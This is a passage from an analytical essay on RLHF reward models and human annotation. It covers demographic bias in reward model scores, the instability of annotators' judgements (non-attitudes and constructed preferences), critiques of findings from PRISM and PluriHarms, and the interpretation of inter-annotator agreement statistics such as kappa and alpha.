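Elle's tests for stereotypes don't have this problem, because they use only the option with the highest score. One test, StereoSet, offers a stereotyped sentence, an anti-stereotyped one and an irrelevant one. UltraRM gave its highest score to the stereotype in 46% of cases and to the anti-stereotype in 35%. Beaver scored each of the three options highest about a third of the time, which suggests it could hardly do the task. These results are relevant to an intended norm, since designers who want fairness presumably don't want stereotypes to earn higher scores. The seven models didn't share a common pattern, which shows that a reward model can depart from such a norm in its own way. Elle ran all the models in 2024, so the specific figures may not describe current ones.

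### Agreement with real choices

Li and colleagues measured, without using a softmax, how often each of nine reward models (2 to 27 billion parameters) put two responses in the same order as the PRISM participant who had rated them. For each attribute, they then calculated the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of agreement.

| Attribute | Gap, lowest to highest across the nine models (percentage points) | Models with a significant difference (p < 0.05) |
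|---|---:|---:|
| Religion | 7.8–16.1 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 4.2–11.1 | 4 |
| Ethnicity | 3.5–8.4 | 9 |
| Location | 2.7–8.1 | 8 |
| Marital status | 2.0–7.3 | 7 |
| Education | 2.5–6.0 | 2 |
| Gender | 0.8–5.6 | 4 |
| Age | 1.0–5.4 | 8 |
| Employment | 1.3–5.3 | 8 |

The size of a gap between groups is a poor guide to whether the difference is real, because when there are many small groups, the best and worst will differ somewhat by chance. One model had a gap of 10.1 points between religious groups that wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.22). The gaps between ethnic groups were smaller, but they were significant for all nine models. Even these p-values may be too low, because each participant contributed many comparisons and the chi-squared test treats them as independent.

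Reward models predict some groups' choices better than others', usually by a few percentage points, and this pattern is too consistent to be due to chance alone. It is harder to tell from PRISM whether the difference comes from the groups' values or their prompts.

Li and colleagues also propose a repair, FaRM, and report that it works. FaRM trains the reward model further, adding a loss term that encourages it to treat responses representing different groups' perspectives equally. This is a reasonable aim for questions on which a developer wants to stay neutral. But equal treatment is itself an ethical norm that somebody has to choose. If a false belief about vaccines were more common in one group, a designer who cared about honesty would want the response expressing it to score lower.

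### Describing the user to the model

The choice of annotators would matter less if a reward model could adjust its scores to a description of the user, because a developer could train it once and specify afterwards whose values it should apply. Elle tried adding a short self-description to the prompt, telling the model to answer as a member of a group, and inserting a question about the person with its answer. None of the three methods reliably brought the scores closer to the group's opinions. The changes were small, and most models did better with no description.

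Ghate and colleagues had more success, perhaps because they described what a person values instead of which group the person belongs to. They built 18 value profiles from answers to the World Values Survey, an international study of moral and cultural beliefs, and combined them with 16 sets of style preferences, such as for warm or concise replies. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, wrote pairs of responses to PRISM prompts that took opposite sides on a value or differed in style. This gave 165,888 comparisons in which one response fitted the user's profile better.

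The researchers tested two trained reward models and four general language models prompted to act as judges. Without a profile, accuracy was around 42%, below the 50% expected from guessing. The best model reached about 75% when given the whole profile of around 200 statements about values. With only the relevant statements, accuracy rose above 99%. That figure is partly a product of the design, because the researchers kept only conversations for which GPT-4.1 chose correctly when it saw just the relevant information. The result shows that the task is possible, but models might be less accurate on ordinary conversations.

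The profile had the most effect on the values applied by large language models acting as judges. When a user's values favoured one response and her stylistic preferences favoured the other, the models tended to choose the one that matched her stylistic preferences. Without a profile, they also favoured secular values and verbose, confident language. The same bias towards confident language produced the high score for response A. Here it appears in models whose developers used many different sources of labels, so replacing one pool of annotators with another might not remove it.

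### Resemblance and cause

None of these audits shows that a reward model resembles a group because of that group's labels. The base model may already have had the same leanings, and people who labelled nothing can share the annotators' opinions.

One of Elle's seven models is instructive here. The developers of Starling trained it on AI feedback, yet on OpinionQA its ordering of the groups correlated at between 0.84 and 0.96 with those of the other five models in the cluster. Whatever these models have in common, it can't simply be the group membership of the people who labelled their data. (Human labels may have shaped the AI that supplied Starling's feedback, so some indirect influence is possible.)

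Li and colleagues suspect that location, ethnicity and religion stand out because companies hire annotators in regions where people speak good English and wages are low. They suggest that gender and education matter less because annotators are more evenly divided on these. This is a plausible guess, but they had no record of who labelled the data. Their comparison of two reward models with the same base is slightly better evidence about the cause. The gap between religious groups was 14.9 points for RM-Mistral-7B and 9.9 for Eurus-RM-7B. Since the base was the same, the difference must come from later training. The annotators could explain it, but the two preference datasets also differ in their prompts and responses.

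A direct test would have two groups of annotators label the same response pairs, then train a reward model on each group's labels, starting from the same base model. Researchers would then check, on new pairs where the groups disagree, whether each reward model gives a higher score to the response its own group preferred. Any two sets of labels produce somewhat different models, so they would also need to train models on random halves of the annotators. Only a difference larger than the one between those halves would count as an effect of the group. The experiment by Ali and colleagues comes closest to this test and is the reason to believe that annotators' backgrounds have some causal effect. It gives no precise estimate for reward models, and its effects concern two qualities in one subject area.

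### Whether annotators should represent the public

If the choice of annotators matters, the obvious remedy is to hire a representative sample of the public. Ali and colleagues support a similar approach, arguing that safety judgements reflect particular demographic perspectives, that a few developers shouldn't settle them alone, and that expert knowledge "should serve democratic inclusion rather than replace it". They also think *Constitutional AI* and similar methods risk imposing a narrow set of values by fixing the principles in advance.

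The case for using a representative sample of annotators is strong when the intended norm depends on how people react to what they read. Whether a remark is disrespectful depends largely on how it strikes the people it is about, and a team of engineers can easily misjudge that. But a representative sample isn't always right even for these norms. If a remark insults a group that makes up 2% of the population, people outside that group will supply nearly all the labels.

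Representative annotators could still fail to teach a reward model the honesty norm. Suppose 73% of the public prefers the overconfident supplement answer and 90% of pharmacists prefer the honest one. A reward model trained on judgements from both groups would score the honest answer higher only if pharmacists made up more than 36% of the annotators, and a representative sample would contain hardly any. The designer would do better to hire pharmacists, or to train and screen other annotators until they could apply the norm. The second option is closer to what Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT.

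The results from Ali and colleagues don't clearly favour representation either. They conclude that "inclusive approaches enhance safety outcomes", mainly because models became less toxic when the training data kept every rating instead of only the majority verdict. But they measured toxicity with GPT-4o-mini, using a definition they wrote into its instructions. By that measure, models trained on women's labels were less toxic than models trained on men's, so a developer who wanted the lowest score would have reason to hire only women. The objection that this would be unfair to men rests on a view about who ought to have a say, which the toxicity scores can't support or refute.

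A developer may also not be able to get a representative sample. Ali and colleagues aimed for a balanced mix, but only 19% of their participants called themselves conservative or rather conservative, and 4% were over 60. They also excluded about a quarter of their initial recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too quickly or giving suspiciously uniform answers. These checks are sensible, but they may remove some kinds of people more often than others.

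Part of the dispute goes away if the public chooses the norm but doesn't label the data. People could deliberate about whether an assistant should ever sound more certain than the evidence allows, and annotators who understand the evidence could then apply the rule the public chose. This doesn't help if the designers and the public still disagree after deliberating. Designers who still intended the honesty norm could find annotators to teach it, but they would need another argument for why an assistant used by that public should follow it.

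## How the way of asking changes the answer

In the supplement example, we have so far assumed that the 73% of annotators who chose the overconfident answer actually preferred it. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that changing a question's format can reverse the answers of people who do have an opinion. A developer could therefore state the norm clearly, hire suitable annotators, and still train a reward model on answers that depended on how the question was asked.

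### Answers from people with no opinion

*The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (Converse, 1964) compared the answers Americans gave to the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many people switched sides between interviews, yet the totals hardly changed. Answers four years apart were about as strongly correlated as answers two years apart. If people had been changing their minds, more of them should have done so over the longer period. Converse proposed that some people had stable opinions and the rest picked a side at random each time. Researchers call these random answers non-attitudes.

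Someone who guesses between two sides will switch answers half the time when asked again. If 30% of people switch, and only guessers switch, then 60% of people are guessing. That conclusion is extreme and doesn't follow from the data alone, because someone with a real but moderate opinion might also switch after reading a vague question differently on different days.

The same reasoning applies to labels. Suppose a share $g$ of annotators guess, and a share $q$ of the others choose the overconfident answer A. The total share choosing A is then

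$$p = \frac{g}{2} + (1-g)\,q$$

If 73% of annotators choose A, some of them may have guessed at random between the two options. If nobody guessed, the 73% are all real judgements. If 30% guessed, 83% of the others chose A, and if 54% guessed, all of the others did. One round of labels can't distinguish these cases. Asking the same people again would, because the share who switched answers would be 0%, 15% or 27%, respectively.

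Pure guessing by annotators weakens the preference a reward model learns but doesn't reverse it. With 30% guessing, the model scores answer A 1.0 higher than the other answer, compared with about 1.6 higher if it had learned only from the annotators who had a view.

### Preferences formed while answering

People may also form a real preference, but only once somebody asks for it. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviews two decades of experiments on this. In the best-known ones, which he and Sarah Lichtenstein began publishing in 1971, people chose between two bets and also named the lowest price at which they would sell each. They ran one version in a Las Vegas casino with these bets:

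- an 11/12 chance to win 12 chips and a 1/12 chance to lose 24
- a 2/12 chance to win 79 chips and a 10/12 chance to lose 5

A safer bet and a riskier one are each worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But 87% of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. When people set a price, they seem to start from the amount they could win and adjust it down too little. When they choose, they pay more attention to the chance of winning.

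The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to eliminate these reversals by offering special incentives, letting people say they were indifferent and having economists run the sessions, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them only in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. An annotator who compares two responses and moves on to the next pair works under none of these conditions.

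The 1971 experiments compared choosing with pricing, although Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this literature to RLHF, describe the result as a reversal between choosing and rating. In earlier work by Slovic and Lichtenstein, ratings of a bet's attractiveness behaved more like choices. Better evidence about ratings comes from a problem about two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives but at a higher cost per life. When asked to choose, 67% of people took the programme that saved more lives. Other people filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally attractive, and their answers implied that only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives. Slovic groups this matching task with rating scales because both require people to weigh one quality against another, whereas a choice lets them go by whichever quality matters most to them.

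If he is right, a comparison exaggerates the importance of the quality that annotators consider most important, which could help an ethical norm. In another experiment, people tended to choose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher cash value on the computer, probably because choosing prompts people to look for good reasons. Annotators who consider accuracy the main purpose of a health answer might therefore choose the honest response B more often than their ratings would suggest. Those who think the main purpose is to settle the user's question might choose it less often, so neither format is automatically closer to the intended norm.

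### Choices on a labelling form

| Design choice | How it could change the label | A check |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison or rating | A comparison may give extra weight to one quality | Collect both from the same people and see whether they agree |
| No way to answer "can't judge" | People without a view have to guess | Offer the option to half the annotators and count how many use it |
| Order of the responses | Some annotators may favour the one they read first | Swap the order at random |
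| Wording | A striking word may influence people who would otherwise agree | Ask the same thing in two ways |
| Time allowed | Hurried annotators may rely on tone or length | Give some annotators longer |

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend an "unsure" option and advise developers not to penalise annotators for using it. This would help with the supplement question if annotators who had never seen the trials admitted they couldn't judge. It wouldn't remove those who wrongly believed they knew the answer, and they may be especially likely to choose A.

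A rewording test needs two questions that mean the same thing. "Which answer is better?" and "Which answer fits the evidence?" are about different qualities, so a different result wouldn't show that wording matters. Swapping the order of the answers leaves the question unchanged. If 73% of annotators chose A when it came first and 61% when it came second, position would account for part of the apparent preference for A.

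### Repeated ratings in PRISM

Ghafouri and colleagues measured how often annotators contradict themselves by comparing the scores each person gave to similar items in PRISM, a dataset in which participants scored the responses of competing models. They found the similar pairs with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that a program can measure how alike they are. In 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%), the same person's scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

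Not all of these are contradictions. The prompts were identical in 135 of the 136 pairs, but the responses were also identical in only 65. In the other pairs, participants may have noticed a real difference. The team also reports that the median participant gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs. That figure probably comes from a much larger set in an appendix, where 54.9% of 43,933 pairs at the same similarity threshold were inconsistent. Many of these may be two models' answers to one prompt, and people are supposed to score different answers differently.

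The strictest test kept only cases in which the prompt, response and model were identical, which left 44 inconsistent pairs. The team used its judgement to sort these into four types: non-attitudes, constructed preferences, measurement artefacts (such as a misread task), and genuine but unsettled views.

| Content | Non-attitude | Constructed preference | Artefact | Genuine but unsettled |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
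| Greetings, thanks and similar | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Factual | 7 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Subjective | 0 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Ethical or political | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Tasks, such as writing a story | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 25 | 14 | 4 | 1 |

One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The team counts this as a constructed preference because the answer could seem either balanced or evasive.

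The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the 44 inconsistent repeats. This doesn't give the rate of non-attitudes in PRISM, because the team selected these cases for their inconsistency and doesn't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. The pattern in the table also results partly from how the team classified cases. It called a case a non-attitude when it could think of no plausible preference about the content. In an appendix, the team describes PRISM's scores as holistic ratings of full conversations. If so, someone could reasonably score "You're welcome" highly after a useful conversation and poorly after a useless one.

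The table offers little support for the team's claim that these failures are common for the value judgements that matter most to alignment. Only four of the 44 cases were ethical or political, and the team classed none of them as a non-attitude. Also, most reward models learn from comparisons rather than ratings like these. The person who scored the Kanye answer 87 and 54 might have preferred it to the same rival answer both times.

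### Reworded requests in PluriHarms

Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) built the second dataset, described in *PluriHarms*, to study disagreement about harm. They asked 100 people in the United States to rate how harmful it would be for an AI assistant to answer each of 150 prompts. Everyone rated all the prompts, in random order, on a scale from 0, illustrated by a question about the weather in Seattle, to 100, illustrated by a request for help trafficking children. A language model had written 11 versions of each request, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and the team kept at most two of each, favouring borderline cases. The average ratings correlated at 0.59 with the prompts' intended levels of harm, so the participants were responding to the content at least to some extent.

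Participants rated prompts, not responses, so their ratings aren't reward model labels, but they do involve a judgement that developers often want from annotators. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three of the pairs equivalent in meaning.

| Request | Average ratings of the two versions | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 points |
|---|---:|---:|
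| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety controls | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Across the three pairs, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0.

The last two pairs may not be equivalent. One version of the app prompt includes the words "without exploiting them", and the team elsewhere treats such safety phrases as making a request less harmful. The first reactor prompt asks how to increase reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, whereas the second asks how to maximise power output, which sounds less like sabotage. The language model may well have written the two versions in each pair to differ in harm. One researcher made all the judgements of equivalence, and the team acknowledges that others could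 disagree.

For the app, though, a real difference in meaning probably doesn't explain the changes in ratings. If the safety phrase had mattered, most people's ratings should have moved in the same direction. Instead, they moved in both directions and largely cancelled out, as they would if people's judgements were unstable, so the averages differ by only 1.1 points. The 14.9-point gap for the reactor is systematic, so collecting more ratings of the same two prompts wouldn't remove it. Whether it is an error depends on whether the second request really is less harmful.

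On the four pairs that did differ in meaning, 7.9% of people's ratings moved more than 15 points in the direction the team considered wrong. One person rated a prompt about children tormenting a cat at 100 and a more graphic version at 6. Carelessness could explain this and some of the other large swings. The median participant took 65 minutes for a session that also included 60 questionnaire items, which leaves less than 26 seconds per prompt.

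Counting every gap of at least 15 points gives a much higher rate of inconsistency, 35.7% across the seven pairs. But the team chose 15 points because it was roughly one standard deviation of people's score differences, and about 32% of any bell curve lies more than one standard deviation from the middle. The larger gaps are better evidence of inconsistency. In a wider set of 3,000 pairs, 14.7% differed by at least two of the person's own standard deviations, compared with about 5% on a bell curve, though some of those pairs would also have differed in meaning.

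The team also surveyed 15 people with two pairs of reworded PluriHarms prompts, but this survey adds very little. Two of the 15 gave scores at least 15 points apart, which is hard to reconcile with the team's reported average shift of 17.7 points.

### Do inconsistent annotators judge harm more leniently?

Ghafouri and colleagues make a stronger claim about PluriHarms, that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency. When they split annotators at the median inconsistency score, the more consistent half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average. Across individuals, inconsistency correlated with average harm rating at −0.65. If both findings are right, noisy annotators make a dataset more permissive, and averaging their ratings won't correct the bias.

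The measure doesn't use repeated questions. Three language models sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator $a$ and theme $t$ with at least five prompts, the team then calculated

$$I_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{expected variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}$$

A low value means the annotator rated the prompts in a theme alike. This is a strange measure of consistency for PluriHarms, whose prompts range by design from harmless to harmful. An annotator who distinguishes mild privacy questions from serious ones will have a higher value than one who gives them all the same score.

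Another possible explanation is that strict annotators rate everything near 100 and so have less room to vary. Dividing by each annotator's own variance corrects for the simplest version of this, because someone who rates every prompt between 90 and 100 has low variance both above and below the line. But the upper limit can still distort the comparison if a strict annotator reaches it only on the harmful prompts. Suppose two annotators judge ten prompts the same way, except that one adds 30 points to every rating and the other subtracts 30, and neither can go beyond 0 or 100. The first would give 100 to every prompt they would otherwise rate 70 or higher, and the second would give 0 to every prompt they would otherwise rate 30 or lower.

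| Annotator | Five prompts in a harmful theme | Five other prompts | Inconsistency |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Strict | 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0.03 |
| Lenient | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 0.33 |

The lenient annotator appears over ten times as inconsistent as the other, although neither has contradicted themselves. The result would be reversed in a theme of mostly harmless prompts, so this effect explains the correlation only if the themes lean towards harmful prompts. They may, since they are categories of harm, but the team doesn't report checking this. It could do so by measuring inconsistency on the equivalent pairs and seeing whether the link with leniency remained.

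### What happened when the team removed annotators

According to the paper's abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts and moves average ratings by over 13 points. Both figures seem too high. The average ratings of the two halves of the annotators differ by 13.2 points, so dropping one half would move the overall average by only about 6.6.

The team repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 (7.3%). The published figure of 18.6% matches the sum of these percentages, although the two filters would not be applied together.

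Some verdicts would also change if the team removed half the annotators at random. If 53 of 100 annotators rate a prompt above 50, there is about a one-in-five chance that fewer than half of a random sample of 50 annotators will do so. PluriHarms contains many borderline prompts, and the team doesn't report a comparison with random halves, so the 17 changes may be due more to the smaller pool than to inconsistency.

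Removing less consistent annotators raises the harm ratings, but that doesn't make the ratings more accurate. If the designers intended the assistant to answer security researchers' questions, the lenient annotators might have applied the norm better.

### Replies from defenders of current practice

Ghafouri and colleagues discuss several objections. One is that statisticians already have models for noisy annotators. A developer can, for example, give each annotator a weight $w_a$ in the Bradley–Terry formula:

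$$P_a(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w_a (r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Training would push the weight of an annotator who always guesses towards zero. The team replies that a single noise model would fail to distinguish types of bad answer that need different remedies, and that their evidence shows a bias in one direction. The second point depends on the doubtful link with leniency, but the first is stronger. A weight can account for an annotator who guesses, but the developer has to vary the form of the question to find out whether a stable preference for A reflects the norm or the order of the answers.

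Errors from guessing average out in a large dataset. They shrink the gap between two scores but leave the same response ahead. But if a form influences most annotators in the same direction, collecting more labels with it would only reproduce that effect more precisely.

The team says the inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, which would count against the simpler explanation that annotators weren't paying attention. However, it gives no figures for this. The cause matters because careless annotators need more time or closer supervision, whereas a question on which attentive people have no view probably shouldn't be in the dataset.

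The PluriHarms ratings also contain evidence that people weren't answering at random. Li, Mire and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 100 of one person's ratings and asked it to predict that person's other 50. Its predictions were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 25.4 when it worked from everyone's average ratings. If people had answered at random, their own ratings wouldn't have helped. The improvement may not come from settled moral views, though, because a habit of using the top of the scale would also make someone easier to predict.

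### Testing labels before training

A basic repeat test is cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that 5–8% of each annotator's items should be repeats, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't just remember their answers. For 10,000 labels at $0.50 each, repeating 5% would add $250 to a budget of $5,000. They also suggest rewording 10–15% of the items and showing different versions to different annotators. This requires few extra labels, but someone has to make sure that each pair is equivalent.

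The developer can't rely on annotators' backgrounds instead, because the team found that age, education, politics and other traits explained almost none of the variation in its PluriHarms inconsistency measure. That measure partly reflects how people use the scale, so the finding may not hold for repeat tests.

A repeat test checks a label's reliability, not its validity. If a label fails, that is a good reason to give it less weight, but nobody has yet shown that doing so produces a better reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues call this an open empirical question. Researchers could test it by training one reward model on labels from the more consistent annotators and another on an equally large random sample of labels, then comparing both models' judgements with verdicts from a reference panel.

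## What agreement between annotators can show

A repeat test compares an annotator's labels with her own earlier ones. Developers more often report how much different annotators agree, because they can calculate this from any dataset in which several people labelled the same items. This figure is easy to misread, partly because people can often agree by chance.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

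Raw agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. Suppose two raters check the same 100 responses against the honesty norm. Each finds 90 acceptable, and their verdicts match on 84.

| | Second rater: acceptable | Second rater: unacceptable |
|---|---:|---:|
| First rater: acceptable | 82 | 8 |
| First rater: unacceptable | 8 | 2 |

Two raters who gave out verdicts at random in the same proportions would do nearly as well. Both would say "acceptable" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of responses and "unacceptable" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82%. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance to perfect agreement that the raters covered, with $p_o$ for observed agreement and $p_e$ for chance agreement:

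$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

The low figure is fair here because the second rater rejected only two of the ten responses the first rater rejected, when chance alone would have produced one. These labels would be of very little use to a developer who needs examples of dishonesty to train on.

Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead. It equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance, and in this example it is almost the same as kappa. According to *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), alpha has the practical advantage that it can handle more than two raters, missing ratings, and scales on which some disagreements are larger than others. Kappa and alpha use the same scale, and a negative value of either means that raters disagree more than expected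 by chance.

Two sets of labels with the same raw agreement can have very different values of alpha. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated the labelling from 14 published studies. In one of them, on moral rhetoric, pairs of people agreed 84.7% of the time and alpha was 0.46. The raw agreement is about the same as in the example above, but the labels must have been more evenly divided, because an alpha of 0.46 with 84.7% agreement implies chance agreement of about 72%.

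Kappa can also be low when raters agree on almost every item. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), two raters checked whether 100 altered scenarios had changed in the intended way. One said yes to all of them and the other to 98, so they agreed on 98%, but kappa was 0.00 because nearly all their answers were yes. Safety labels are often this lopsided, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside chance-corrected statistics.

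### How much annotators disagree about responses

Kappa is simpler to calculate for comparisons. If the form shuffles the two responses and annotators can't choose a tie, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the raw agreement minus one. In figures from 2022, InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers 63% of the time, which gives about 0.26.

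OpenAI also hired a second group of annotators from the same vendors without screening them. They agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, more than the screened group did. The screening had favoured people whose labels matched the researchers' own, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. The gap between the groups is under five percentage points and might not reappear in another sample, but ranking them by internal agreement would have favoured the group whose labels had not been checked against the researchers'.

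*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of why annotators disagree about responses. It uses the individual labels behind two datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared each of about 10,000 pairs and could call a tie. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5, and the study treated the difference between two responses' scores as a preference. If we leave out pairs on which everyone called a tie or had only a slight preference, annotators preferred different responses in 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. Weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that counts larger disagreements more heavily, was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2.

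To find the causes of disagreement, the team drew up ten categories from a sample of disputed pairs. Three members then sorted 50 new pairs from each dataset into these categories, and could assign a pair to more than one.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Request open to different readings | 20% | 22% |
| One refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
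| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Artistic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Answering against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |

Most of these disagreements are about style. The ethical disputes are about refusals, and they are common in MultiPref but rare in HelpSteer2. In one such dispute, a user asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response lists some, and the other says physical discipline isn't acceptable.

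Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes, but their method can't fully support this. They inferred the causes by reading the responses, without asking the annotators. Their "errors" category covers mistakes in the responses, and they had no category for annotators who clicked carelessly. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a researcher looking for a sensible reason for a disagreement will usually find one. The results do show that sensible reasons were available for most disputes, so it is unwise to treat every minority label as an error.

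### The limit that disagreement puts on a test

Unreliable labels also restrict what a developer can learn by comparing them with a reward model's scores. Suppose every label is the sum of a stable part and a random error, and the errors are unrelated to anything else. A classical result in psychometrics then gives the correlation that a researcher will observe between two measurements $X$ and $Y$:

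$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\rho_X \, \rho_Y} \;\le\; \sqrt{\rho_X \, \rho_Y}$$

Here $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$ are the reliabilities of the two measurements, meaning the share of the variation in each that isn't random error. A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so its reliability is 1. If the labels have a reliability of 0.6, the correlation can't exceed $\sqrt{0.6}$, or about 0.77, however good the model is. An observed correlation of 0.70 would then be about 90% of the maximum. Averaging three such labels for each response raises their reliability to 0.82 and the limit to about 0.90.

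*Observational Equivalence* contains a pattern of this kind. In the seven studies with more reliable human labels, people agreed with each other at an average alpha of 0.61, and all but one of the language models agreed with people at between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, agreement between people fell to 0.28 and agreement between models and people to between 0.29 and 0.44. The formula allows a model to agree with people better than they agree with each other, because two sets of errors lower the agreement between two people and only one set lowers the agreement between a model and a person. If alpha is treated as a rough stand-in for reliability, the limit on agreement between a model and people would be about 0.53 when people agree with each other at 0.28.

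The formula fails if the errors aren't random. If annotators and a reward model both favour answers with a firm tone, that shared preference counts as part of the stable signal and raises the correlation. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) cites evidence that uncertain human labels can make an automatic judge's correlation with people look too high. A high correlation therefore doesn't prove that the annotators and the model measured the right thing, though a low one may be due to problems with the labels.

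Accuracy has a similar limit, since even a perfect model mispredicts the labels of the 27% who choose response B. For a whole dataset, the limit depends on how the disagreement is spread. If every pair in InstructGPT's data had been equally divisive, the observed agreement of 72.6% would mean a split of about 84 to 16 on each pair, and a perfect model would predict 84% of labels. If 45% of the pairs had been unanimous and the rest evenly split, agreement would still have been 72.6%, but a perfect model would have predicted only that share of labels. The actual reward models reached 72.4%, which could have been close to the limit or more than ten points below it.

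Zhang and colleagues' reward models also seem to be near some limit. Those that produced a single score predicted individual labels with an accuracy of 64% to 66% on MultiPref and 67% to 68% on HelpSteer2. On MultiPref, two much larger models, of 27 and 70 billion parameters, did no better than the team's own 8-billion-parameter models. (The comparison isn't quite fair, since the larger ones hadn't trained on MultiPref.)

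A developer also cannot recover the level of agreement from a trained reward model. The team tested whether small gaps between two scores identified the pairs on which annotators had strongly disagreed. The single-score models got between 0.40 and 0.49 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5. Models that the team trained to also predict the spread of opinion got 0.58 to 0.65, at about the same accuracy. Even these models are a poor substitute for keeping each annotator's answer.

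### Agreement on ethical questions

Recent figures for ethical judgements vary widely. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) had three annotators from a pool of five judge each of 500 short scenarios from ETHICS, an existing collection of moral test questions. The annotators decided, for example, whether an act was wrong or an excuse reasonable. They agreed 88.1% of the time, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.755, but agreed much less often on the reasons. The team had selected short, clear scenarios, so agreement would probably be lower on the questions that users bring to an assistant.

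Three annotators in *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) judged 100 everyday dilemmas. Pairs of them agreed only 65% to 69% of the time about which action was preferable, with kappas between 0.30 and 0.38. But when the same people judged whether the person described would benefit, Fleiss' kappa was 0.92. The paper attributes the difference to the ambiguity of what is right overall. General carelessness can't explain it, because careless raters would have disagreed often on both questions.

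This kind of ambiguity may come from the moral question or only from the annotation form. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) reports a kappa between human raters of 0.90 for care and harm, 0.66 for authority, 0.64 for proportionality, and lower values for equality, loyalty and purity. It attributes the lower agreement to a scoring guide that is hard to apply consistently to those topics. If that is right, a better guide would raise agreement without changing anyone's moral views. The number of options also affects agreement. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment*, agreement between people and a language model about which verdict a text had reached was 0.35 to 0.45 with five verdict categories and 0.79 to 0.90 with two.

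Other disagreements look more like real disputes. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that board-certified psychiatrists did not reliably agree on whether AI responses were therapeutically appropriate, and describes their differences as normative, arising from the frameworks they work in. The psychiatrists knew the subject and were probably not guessing, so more training in psychiatry wouldn't obviously lead them to agree.

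In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people rated the harmfulness of the same 150 requests. Li and colleagues argue that the raters' disagreement is "not simply 'noise'". For example, people with more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher harm ratings, and more educated people gave lower ones. These effects are small. Annotators' traits explained 2.3% of the variation in ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis allowed for combinations of traits, while features of the requests explained 27.3%. Some of the disagreement is therefore systematic, but much of the rest could be personal moral conviction, different use of the scale, or guessing.

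A low kappa is therefore a reason to investigate the disagreement before discarding labels. If the same annotators change their answers when asked again, guessing is a likely cause. If they agree after the developer clarifies the question, the question was ambiguous. A moral disagreement should persist through both checks, and in that case there is no special reason to treat the majority's answer as the intended norm.

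### Agreement for the wrong reasons

High agreement needs as much investigation as low agreement, because anything that annotators share can produce it, including joint practice or a similar background. Joint practice probably produced agreement among the coders in *Value Imprint*. In the *DICES Dataset* (2023), in which a diverse crowd rated the safety of chatbot conversations, Latine raters agreed with each other significantly more than other groups did. A developer could therefore raise the agreement figure by hiring only Latine raters, but the higher figure would not show whether the labels had improved.

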